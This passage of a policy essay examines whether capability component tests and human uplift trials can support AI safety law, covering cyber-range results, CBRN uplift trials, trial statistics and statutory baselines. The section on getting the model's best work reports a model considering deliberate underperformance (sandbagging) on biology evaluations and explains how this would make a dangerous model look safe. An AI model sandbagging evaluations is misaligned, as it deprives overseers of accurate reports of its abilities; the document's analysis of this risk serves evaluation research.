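*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern in a newer OpenAI model. The model solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once but averaged 59 percent on scenarios that run from start to finish. "At least once" is a generous standard, because a model that usually fails can still meet it with enough attempts.

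Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* offers the explanation that models good at single tasks often fail when they have to put tasks in order, choose between branches, or fix errors they caused. Irregular concludes that isolated tests understate the danger. But if those tests miss such failures, they should overstate it.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is

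0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Ten separate tests would each show a 90 percent success rate, and the attack would fail about two times in three.

In longer chains, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. To complete 32 independent steps 30 percent of the time, a model needs to succeed at each step about 96.3 percent of the time. To complete them 60 percent of the time, it needs about 98.4 percent. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are few, so luck may explain some of the change. But a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the success rate, and an inspector who looked only at isolated exercises could easily miss it.

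The steps of a real attack are rarely independent, so a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time on each of ten steps tested separately could complete the whole attack anywhere from 0 to 90 percent of the time. The rate would be 90 percent if its failures all fell in the same runs, and 0 if no two failures fell in the same run.

The calculation also assumes that one failure ends the attack. A model that notices a failure and tries again can do far better.

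| Success per attempt | Attempts allowed at each step | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 1 | 35% |
| **90%** | 2 | 90% |
| **50%** | 1 | 0.1% |
| **50%** | 5 | 73% |

A regulator might clear the model in the last two rows because it fails half the time at every step. That would be a serious false negative, because with five attempts at each step the model completes the whole attack nearly three times in four.

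Retrying works only if the model recognizes its mistakes, the next attempt has a fresh chance of success, and the failed attempt does no lasting damage. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time and retries once whenever it notices a failure. It will complete ten steps 90 percent of the time if it notices every failure, but only 57 percent of the time if it notices half of them. In a defended network, the first mistake might set off an alarm and lock the attacker out. AISI's early networks had no such penalty. The laboratory novices could start again as often as they liked within eight weeks, but hardly any of them finished, perhaps because they couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

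The newest models seem to be much better at recovering. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

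AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test measured performance rather than uplift. Even so, the models succeeded in every completed run, which is hard to reconcile with a chain of steps in which the first failure ends the attempt.

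An AI may not have to complete the whole attack chain itself. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model taking over a system that a different model had already partly compromised, which saved time and money. Testers who always start from an untouched network would miss what a model can do when it continues another model's attack.

### What one tool can change

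The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could get through an intrusion into a live corporate network without help. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. When the firm gave the fifteenth-ranked model an attack harness, software that supports a model through an intrusion, that model matched Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

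This result is some of the best evidence for counting components, since a single tool, the harness, made an enormous difference. It is also a problem for a rule that counts only the components in the model, because the fifteenth-placed model itself did not change. Internet access would have made no difference to the invented System B, yet it and the harness would each be one item on a list of tools. Booz Allen learned how much the harness mattered by running the test.

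### Counting what a bomb takes

Political scientists have faced a similar problem in judging which states could build nuclear weapons. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke scored each country's latent ability by adding up seven resources, including uranium deposits, electricity, nitric acid production and several kinds of specialist. Few governments publish how many metallurgists they employ with nuclear weapons skills, so Jo and Gartzke inferred the presence of some specialists from ordinary industries such as steelmaking.

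Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, objected that indices of this kind misclassify countries. General industry could give a state a high score even if the state had no way to make the fuel for a bomb. He preferred to ask whether a state had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel into plutonium. An index of domestic resources can also underrate a state that imports the crucial technology. Pakistan, for instance, built its enrichment program on centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s.

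Adding up points also lets plentiful electricity offset missing uranium, even though electricity can't replace uranium in practice. Sagan's alternative is still a component test, but it focuses on the component that is hardest to obtain and replace. For AI, that suggests choosing components close to the bottleneck. Questions about specific hazards are closer to it than questions about general science, and skill at recovering from errors may be closer still.

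Neither kind of count can be tested just by looking at which countries have built a bomb. Japan has the industry and the fuel plants but has chosen not to build one, so its lack of weapons does not show that a count is wrong to rate it as capable. Similarly, a year without a catastrophic AI-assisted attack would not show that the models on sale were incapable of helping with one.

### How the errors change over time

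Studies of models from 2025 and early 2026 mostly point to false positives. Those models had the knowledge and many of the separate skills but still failed at much of the longer work. There is less direct evidence of false negatives, and the Booz Allen result is the clearest case. As models get better at recovering from errors, false negatives should become more common wherever regulators are reassured by middling scores on separate steps.

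GPT-5.5's near-perfect results on isolated cybersecurity tasks in May were a false positive, because they overstated what it could do in a network. By December, however, newer models from the same company were completing a harder network every time. In cybersecurity, regulators could therefore reasonably treat success on components as a warning that success on the full task may be only months away.

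Open models trail frontier models, and the size of the gap differs between the two kinds of test. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, reporting an AISI study, puts the lag at about four months overall but about seven months on The Last Ones. AISI found both gaps narrower than the 6 to 10 months in its internal evaluations in 2025. Kimi K3, an open model, has since reached the end of that network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

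Tests become less useful as models improve. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces more than 1,900 biology tasks because models had come close to perfect scores, or beaten humans, on parts of the benchmark it replaces. Once every new model passes a test, it no longer helps a regulator distinguish between them. Whole-network tests have the same problem, but it appears later. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones but makes no progress against the hardened network, so a law that named the easier test would have classed it with plainly more capable models.

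The laboratory trial's result is harder to update for newer models. Participants mostly used models available in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Those models tended to recommend the wrong materials, which later models probably do less often. Clumsy handling and contaminated cells will probably remain problems for longer, unless novices can hand the work to automated equipment.

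## Whether uplift can be measured well enough for law

Even if components predict danger poorly, an uplift test can replace them only if someone can measure uplift reliably. When a result is unclear, researchers can run another study, but a regulator has to decide whether the product stays on sale in the meantime, and a court may have to decide whether the regulator's decision was lawful. The law therefore needs trials precise enough to settle most cases, and a rule for the rest.

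### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete a task with ordinary resources, and an AI raises that to 20 percent. A small trial could easily miss the change, because luck might bring a few extra successes to either group. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, and they call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. To meet both standards, the number of people in each group has to be about

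*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without the AI, *p*₂ is the rate with it, and the constant 7.85 follows from the two standards. The figures in the table come from a slightly fuller version of the formula.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
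| **10%** | 20% | 2 | 200 | 330 |
| **5%** | 10% | 2 | 435 | 720 |
| **10%** | 50% | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| **1%** | 5% | 5 | 285 | 470 |

A fivefold increase in novices' success rate is easy to detect when one in ten succeeds unaided, but hard to detect when only one in a hundred does. For the worst attacks, the unaided rate may be far lower, and a trial with hundreds of novices might produce no successes in either group.

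Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect that would worry safety researchers. Behavioral scientists usually guard most carefully against false alarms, but here missing a danger is worse. With 80 percent power, a trial would miss one in five models whose uplift was exactly at the level of concern, compared with one in twenty at 95 percent. For the same reason, Vaccaro and colleagues are wary of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons. They want results reported both with and without it, because it guards against chance findings when researchers check many measures but can also hide a real risk.

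Developers mostly avoid the largest sample sizes by grading plans on a scale instead of counting successes. A scale captures partial progress, so detecting a difference of one standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary) takes only about 17 people per group. But a plan that earns 60 marks may be no closer to working than one that earns 30 if each contains a mistake that would make it fail.

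### When a trial finds nothing

In a hypothetical trial with 50 people in each group, five succeed without the AI and nine succeed with it, a gain of 8 percentage points. The difference is not statistically significant, so a developer might announce that the model provides no significant uplift. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5.5 points to a gain of about 21.5, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a tripling of the success rate.

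In an equivalence test, the researcher first states a margin, say 10 points, then starts from the opposite assumption, that the AI adds at least that much, and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject it. In the imaginary trial they are not, because the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the gain is about 19 points. The trial therefore shows neither that the AI helps nor that any gain is under 10 points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test whenever researchers find no significant difference. Their version also checks for a large loss, though a safety regulator would care only about the gain.

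Ruling out a gain can take as many people as finding one. If 10 percent succeed with or without the AI, a trial needs about 110 people per group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 10-point gain, and about 445 to rule out a 5-point gain. An equivalence test also improves the developer's incentives, because a small trial will usually fail to rule out the stated gain. If "no significant difference" were enough to clear a model, a developer could most easily clear a dangerous one by running a small, sloppy trial.

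### The early trials

Two trials from 2024 show that a null result from a small trial is weak evidence against uplift. OpenAI gave 100 people research tasks related to creating a biological threat, with 25 in each condition. RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, with four to six in each condition. Vaccaro and colleagues list uplift ratios of 1.15 for OpenAI's trial and 0.94 for RAND's, neither statistically significant. A trial with 25 people per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. With five teams per group, the difference has to be about two standard deviations for the same chance, which is very large. RAND's trial also covered only models from the summer of 2023, so it is mainly of historical interest.

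Few developers followed with their own trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic distinguishes evaluations that rule a danger out from those that rule it in. Most of the company's tests are simple to run and aim to rule danger out, because a model that fails an easy test probably lacks the ability. Human trials are harder to run and closer to the real task, so they mostly serve to rule danger in.

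| Model and date | Group sizes | Result | Safeguards Anthropic chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4**, May 2025 | 8–10 each | Ratio of 2.53 | Stronger level (ASL-3), as a precaution |
| **Claude Sonnet 4**, May 2025 | 8–10 each | Ratio of 1.70 | Standard level (ASL-2) |
| **Claude Opus 4.5**, November 2025 | 10 with AI, 11 without | Ratio of 1.97 | ASL-3, but not the next level |
| **Claude Mythos Preview**, April 2026 | 12 with AI, 6 without | 4.3 critical failures out of 18 | Filters and access controls, at least as strong as ASL-3 |

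In the May 2025 trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out danger. Taking other tests into account, it released the model with stronger safeguards.

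That caution was justified because the margins of error were wide. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent and the control group averaged 25 percent, each plus or minus 13 points. If both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the ratio between them could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the result was consistent with both an acceptable model and one well past the danger level. The trial also did not show that the Opus 4 plans would have worked, since every participant made at least one critical error.

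In a trial of Opus 4.5, biologists with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Before collecting data, Anthropic recorded that an uplift ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, would be an important warning sign. The ratio was 1.97, with an average of 5.8 failures. If just one of the 11 people in the control group had scored about six points lower out of 100, the ratio would have passed 2.

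Measured uplift also depends on which control group is used. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, while those in an earlier trial of Opus 4 on the same task had two, and the extra time helped the people without AI too. Anthropic therefore compared each model with the control group from its own trial. Compared with the earlier control group, Opus 4.5 would have had a ratio of about 2.4. Anthropic's method was fairer, but a developer allowed to choose the control group after the trial could often determine whether its model met a legal threshold.

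For Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the ratio and set a benchmark of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. Participants averaged 4.3, which missed this benchmark but would have met the previous November's benchmark of 4.5. Anthropic had warned that the old threshold was highly conservative and might change, and it gave Mythos Preview strong safeguards against known biological weapons anyway, so the change seems to have done no harm. If the benchmark had been part of a law, though, the change would have turned a positive result into a negative one. The new benchmark also doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't account for how people did without the model.

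### What the newest system cards do instead

Anthropic still ran human trials for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, but the trials described in the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) had small control groups or none. In one trial, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. In another, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, wrote catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help, and Anthropic doesn't mention any team that did so without it.

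The evidence that worried Anthropic most came from a harmless exercise on protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Two of three teams led by general biologists beat all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about 36 times faster. But the exercise had no control group, so this figure depends on the graders' opinion of how long the work would have taken without AI.

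By September the shift had gone further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists uplift trials among its methods but reports no results from people working without the model. Its judgment about novel weapons relies heavily on experts, who rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists gave a 3 and the other gave a 0. No one gave a 4, and Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a world-leading expert.

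Expert ratings are quick, and they suit that threshold better than a trial with novices would, because only specialists can recognize help that a specialist would value. But experts rating uplift have to imagine the comparison that a trial would measure, and with three raters the result may depend on whom the company invited. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the trials would be unlikely to change its assessment.

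### Amazon's larger trial

The closest thing to a legal protocol comes from Amazon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. Each participant wrote a plan for an attack. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether its author had used the pre-release frontier model being tested.

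In each field, one group planned without the model and revised their plans with it the next day. Another group only planned without it, and a third had it from the start. The design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. A gain on a measure counted as material only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and equaled at least 10 percent of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

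Requiring both comparisons guards against a weakness in the revision test. People who revised with the model also had a second day to think, and no group revised without it, so the extra time could explain some of their improvement. But requiring both also makes real uplift easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect, and the two were independent, there would be only a 64 percent chance that both detected it. The Bonferroni correction, which Vaccaro and colleagues distrust, lowers that chance further.

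A performance test and an uplift test can give very different results. In the trial, graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 percent of chemical cases, 68 percent of radiological, 26 percent of nuclear and 19 percent of biological. All four figures exceeded the 10 percent pass mark, but the trial found material uplift only in the radiological scenario. A rule based on expert-level answers, which is one way to read California's statute, would have flagged the model in four fields instead of one.

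The other three flags would not necessarily have been false positives. The rule tests only for evidence of uplift, and about 35 to 50 people per group in each field is too few to rule out a moderate gain. Where the trial did find uplift, the developers added safety training and updated the filters. When they repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

### Stand-in tasks

Better statistics cannot fix a trial that measures the wrong thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure on a stand-in task is reassuring only if anyone who could do the dangerous task could also do the stand-in. If an attacker could buy what the volunteers had to make, the volunteers' failure would be a false negative. A test on paper may also produce a false positive by flagging a model whose users would fail in the laboratory. Nobody carried out the plans in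 Amazon's trial, and Anthropic warns that even a perfect virology protocol would leave a large gap between writing the protocol and carrying it out.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check the stand-ins. Researchers would describe each task with 18 numbers, covering matters such as complexity, the chemistry involved and the materials needed, and use them to calculate how similar two tasks are. They would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to be a useful guide to uplift on the other. In an illustration with assumed values, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88 percent chance that the stand-in is valid, but a similarity of zero still gives 68 percent, so the method will be of little use until someone collects real data. Even then, researchers could validate stand-ins only against other harmless tasks, and would have to judge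 for themselves whether the results carry over to an actual weapon.

Another remedy is to learn why the AI helps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. If a model helps only with planning, a regulator can ask whether planning was what held attackers back. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial too small to give significant results and argues that future studies should concentrate on the mechanisms by which AI helps. Such studies would help in choosing safeguards, but a court asked to apply a numerical threshold would still need an overall figure for uplift.

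### Getting the model's best work

A trial can produce a false negative if participants use the model badly, if filters block their questions, or if testers omit tools that an attacker would add. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more access than the public has, including the ability to fine-tune and versions without safety training. Anthropic already removes safeguards for its trials. It also ran Mythos Preview alone, with extra tools, on the virology task. Those five runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the participants' 4.3, which suggests that the participants used most of the model's ability.

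A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. This would make a dangerous model look safe no matter how many people took part in the test. Anthropic noticed that the version of Mythos 5 without safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though the company thinks this did not change its conclusions. Testers can test several versions of a model and use the best result, as Anthropic does for many automated tests, but this works only if at least one version performs as well as it can.

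Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumption of full effort when the danger is human misuse, since testers can have better access than any attacker. They see no current way to justify it for a model that acts on its own, because testers would have to find the true limit of its abilities.

### Volunteers and release dates

Volunteers differ from attackers in knowledge, motivation and time. Amazon recruited participants using set criteria, which for the biological scenario were at least one relevant college course and no completed biology degree. Each participant also received a page describing the attacker's life and motives. These steps make the group easier to define, but they don't give a student the persistence of someone who has spent a year planning an attack.

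Short trials can bias the result in either direction. A determined attacker may get more from the AI by returning to it after each failure, so a two-day trial would understate the danger. Or the attacker may eventually find everything they need in libraries, so a short deadline would handicap the control group and exaggerate the AI's contribution. Longer trials would reduce both errors, and so would paying participants for results, though *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that bonuses tempt participants to break the rules.

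Longer trials also fall further behind the release of new models. Anthropic has already had to test early versions, and the Sonnet 4 in its 2025 trial was probably less capable than the one it released. Using an old trial to clear a new model risks missing dangerous capabilities. Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores would help once researchers have enough trial results to fit the forecasts to.

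A law could more simply presume that a successor to a dangerous model is dangerous until a trial shows otherwise. Anthropic similarly treats its recent models as if they could significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon, though it says it is hard to be certain whether they could. The presumption would wrongly classify some models as dangerous, particularly smaller versions, but nobody would have to finish a trial before every release.

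### When nobody will work without AI

Every uplift trial needs people who do the task without the AI, and they are becoming harder to find. The clearest evidence comes from software development. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19 percent longer to complete tasks. In August it began a new experiment in which 57 developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

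METR (2026) explains why it does not trust the result. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The time spent on each task was also hard to measure, because developers who set AI agents to work often did something else while they waited.

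Returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the experiment were the ones AI helped most. If AI saves a developer 10 percent of the time on seven tasks and 80 percent on three others of equal length, the average saving is 31 percent. But if the developer withholds those three tasks from the experiment, even a perfectly run one will measure a saving of only 10 percent.

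In a safety trial, that error would be a false negative, and secret use of AI would add to it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that people in a control group can often use commercial AI tools after hours. Suppose that 10 percent of people succeed without AI and 50 percent succeed with it, but a quarter of the control group uses it secretly. The control group's success rate rises to 20 percent, and the measured ratio falls from 5 to 2.5. By the standard Anthropic used in 2025, a model at the danger level would look acceptable.

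A study could also produce a false positive. People who have relied on AI for years may have forgotten how to work without it, or never learned. If so, the control group would do worse than the unaided attackers of a few years ago, making the AI appear to add more than it does.

METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose. These changes suit weapons trials fairly well, since researchers already set the task and could supervise participants in a room with monitored computers. METR also considered assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but more people who dislike working without AI would refuse to join, and the experiment would have less statistical power. Supervision becomes impractical when a trial lasts for weeks, so longer trials, which most closely resemble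 a real plot, will have the least reliable control groups.

### What a court or regulator would need

A statute that refers only to "significant uplift" leaves all of these choices to whoever runs the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids using the colloquial label for such trials as a main term, because the label doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect. The law should therefore name a protocol, and an agency should keep it up to date. The protocol would specify the task, who may take part, how long they have, which tools each group gets and how graders score the work. Two laboratories that follow it should then get similar results, which nobody can expect from the trials so far.

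The tester should register the protocol and the threshold before collecting data. Public registration could help attackers, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep a confidential register and have independent reviewers check each plan in advance. A developer could still argue that a benchmark was too strict, as Anthropic did, but it would have to do so before seeing the next model's results.

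Someone other than the developer should run the trial, or at least choose the participants and hold the data. Deloitte graded Anthropic's 2025 plans, but Anthropic decided what score would count as dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart would also make developers list the assumptions behind their tests, such as the validity of the stand-in task, and have outside experts review the reasons for each. They would stop development of high-risk systems if the reasons were inadequate. This is too severe for an ordinary gap in evidence, since Barnett and Thiergart themselves say developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. A regulator could instead refuse to accept the trial as proof of safety and keep the safeguards in place.

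Finally, the law needs a stated margin and a rule about who bears the burden of proof. If the legal margin were 10 points, the trial that found a gain of 8 points, with an interval from −5.5 to 21.5, could not prove that the gain was above or below it. The model would stay on the market under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power and wait for approval under the MONITOR Act. Because trials of affordable size will often be inconclusive, legislators would have to choose between those outcomes when they write the test.

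## Compared with what, and for whom

Even a perfectly run trial measures uplift only for the kind of people who took part, relative to the resources the researchers gave the control group. If either changes, the same model can have an uplift ratio of 1, 2 or 5, and each figure can be correct. A legal threshold for uplift therefore means little unless the law also specifies the users and the resources available to the control group.

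### Five small steps

A law could compare a new model with what people could do in a fixed past year, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021. It could instead compare the model with what people can do today, either without AI or with everything on the market, including rival models.

Suppose that 10 percent of novices could complete a dangerous task in the fixed year. Five models are then released one after another, and each raises the success rate by a fifth over the one before. Between releases, search engines, manuals and other non-AI tools improve by a tenth. The legal threshold is a ratio of 1.5.

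| Release | Success with the new model | Ratio to the fixed year | Ratio to today's tools without AI | Ratio to today's tools with rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 12.0% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| **2** | 14.4% | 1.44 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| **3** | 17.3% | 1.73 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| **4** | 20.7% | 2.07 | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| **5** | 24.9% | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

If the baseline is the fixed year, the law covers every model from the third release onward. If the baseline is today's non-AI tools, it covers the fourth and fifth. If the baseline also includes rival models, it covers none, even though novices have become two and a half times as likely to succeed.

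Counting rival models also rewards developers for moving in small steps. A company that went from 10 percent to 24.9 percent in one release would exceed the threshold, as would one that got there in two releases that each multiplied the figure by about 1.58. A company that took three releases, each multiplying the figure by about 1.36, would stay within the threshold every time.

The argument for including rival models in the baseline is that the ratio then measures what stopping one release would achieve. If an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model, blocking the new one prevents very little harm. But every developer can make this argument about every other, even though blocking all their models would make a large difference. SB 1047's original wording ruled the argument out.

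The argument is much stronger for some rival models than for others. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can recall it, so a regulator may as well treat its help as permanent. But the regulator could also restrict a rival that runs only on a company's servers. Its filters matter too, because a model that refuses an attacker's questions is no substitute for one that answers them.

A baseline from a fixed year captures the accumulated gain, but it becomes less useful with age. By the fifth release in the example, any model as good as the third exceeds the threshold, including cheap ones that are already widely available. Researchers also can't give today's volunteers the internet as it was in 2021. They would have to reuse an old control group, and Anthropic's trials showed how much that can change a ratio.

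California's working group wanted a baseline closer to today's tools without AI. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the group told policymakers to ask whether AI models present risks beyond those society is "accustomed to from prior technologies", such as search engines. This baseline changes only when ordinary tools do, so it captures the total added risk even if each new model adds only a little. But it is becoming harder to recreate, because search engines now return AI-written answers and fewer people will work without AI. The word "accustomed" also makes the baseline unstable, since people will get accustomed to AI too.

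### Facts that anyone can look up

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both apply a version of this baseline. They exclude risks from information that the public can find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model.

The drafters gave little explanation for the exclusion. The Assembly committee lists it among the amendments that narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office mentions it without giving a reason. But there is a good argument for it. Someone planning a chemical attack might ask a chatbot how a common reaction works and get the answer that any textbook gives. If that counted against the model, developers would have to stop their products from teaching chemistry, and attackers would lose nothing, because they could read the textbook. For facts like this, the exclusion removes false positives while giving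 up almost no protection.

It works less well when a model helps by selecting and combining public facts. Suppose a procedure has five steps with four published methods for each, and only one of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations works. A novice choosing at random would have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. A model's output that identified the right method at every step would contain no new information, yet it would complete nearly all the planning. Real novices do better than chance, but the example shows how a large uplift can come entirely from public facts.

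Whether the exclusion applies to such a model depends on how a court reads "information". If the court considers each fact separately, the exclusion applies and the model falls outside the law. If it considers the plan as a whole, the exclusion doesn't apply, because nobody has published the plan. Patent examiners handle a similar problem with two tests. They check whether a single earlier source already describes the invention, and then whether a skilled person would have found it obvious to combine several sources. The AI statutes have only something like the first test.

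The Assembly committee seems to think that a model's danger comes from the combination. It wrote in its analysis that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can synthesize the information and guide the user through making one. A court that wanted to know what the legislature feared could use this passage to support a narrow reading of the exclusion.

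There is fairly good evidence that combining public facts matters for written work. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model rather than the internet alone. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 34 percent of the model group would have. Both groups could reach the public literature, so much of the gain probably came from what the model did with public knowledge. A court that applied the exclusion to each fact separately could disregard most of that gain.

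The committee's own evidence is weaker. The committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and to obtain protocols for making them. It doesn't mention a comparison group that used only a search engine, so the exercise doesn't show how much the chatbots added.

Troubleshooting is the kind of help most likely to fall outside the exclusion, because nobody has published advice on one novice's particular mistakes. The exclusion may therefore separate a model that finds and arranges documents from one that tutors the user. This is a reasonable distinction, although neither statute makes it explicitly.

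The baseline can also change over time despite the exclusion, which rules out a foundation model as the source but doesn't address web pages copied from a model's output. If those pages count as public sources, every AI-written guide posted online permanently raises the baseline. The statutes also don't set a date for the comparison, so a developer could assess a model in January, when the information was hard to find, and defend it in December, after the information had become widely available.

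Drafters could close part of the gap by asking how long a person with specified training would need to find and assemble the same help without AI. Saving that person an hour would not matter, but saving them a year would. But someone would have to measure the time, which would turn the exclusion into an uplift test, with all its difficulties.

### How much each user gains

Novices, trained people and experts can gain very different amounts from the same model. CSIS recommends testing separately what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without it. It describes a 2026 project in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed specialists, fine-tuned models and a great deal of laboratory work. A novice would gain almost nothing from those models, but an established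 laboratory would gain help it couldn't get from a textbook. On written tasks, novices can gain more than experts, because an expert may already know everything in the model's answers.

A trial that mixes novices and experts can hide a large gain among novices. Suppose half the participants are novices, whose success rate rises from 5 to 25 percent with the AI, and half are experts, whose rate stays at 60 percent. The novices' rate rises fivefold, but the average rises only from 32.5 to 42.5 percent, a ratio of 1.3. A developer that wanted a low figure could get one by recruiting more experts.

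The number of users matters as well as the size of the gain. If *N* people have access to an AI, a share *a* of them attempt an attack, and the AI raises their chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, then

extra successful attacks = *N* × *a* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

The figures below are invented, and they assume that one person in 100,000 in either group would attempt an attack.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
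| **People with access** | 50 million | 10,000 |
| **Expected attempts** | 500 | 0.1 |
| **Success without AI** | 1% | 20% |
| **Success with AI** | 2% | 60% |
| **Uplift ratio** | 2 | 3 |
| **Expected extra successes** | 5 | 0.04 |

Experts have the higher ratio and a gain 40 times as large in percentage points, but the small gain for novices leads to 125 times as many extra attacks. Experts would again rank higher if each of their attacks did more than 125 times as much damage as a novice's, which is quite possible if the expert can cause an epidemic and the novice can poison a few people. Comparing the two groups therefore requires an estimate of severity as well as the ratio and the head count.

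A small gain also has to enable some people to succeed before it can increase the number of attacks. If an AI improves 50 million people's plans from very bad to bad, their average score rises but there are still no attacks. When a law is about a model's reach, this is a good reason to distrust trials that report only scores.

The EU's AI Act takes reach into account. According to the working group's report, as quoted by the Assembly committee, European regulators may consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, or how many registered end users it has. The American laws use revenue instead, which is a poor measure of reach because a free open model can have millions of users and earn its developer nothing.

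The American definitions also require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. They can cover a small gain spread over millions of people if it makes one catastrophe more likely, but not if it produces many lesser harms. Suppose an AI helps criminals take an extra $2,000 in each of a million frauds. The total is $2 billion, twice the statutory threshold for property damage, but no single fraud comes close to qualifying.

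AI also helps defenders. After a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, its staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days, according to CSIS. A trial that recruits people only to play attackers doesn't measure this benefit. The omission matters more in cybersecurity, where people can use the same skill to find a flaw and to repair it, than in a chemical attack, where better treatment for the victims may come too late.

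### When the AI has no user

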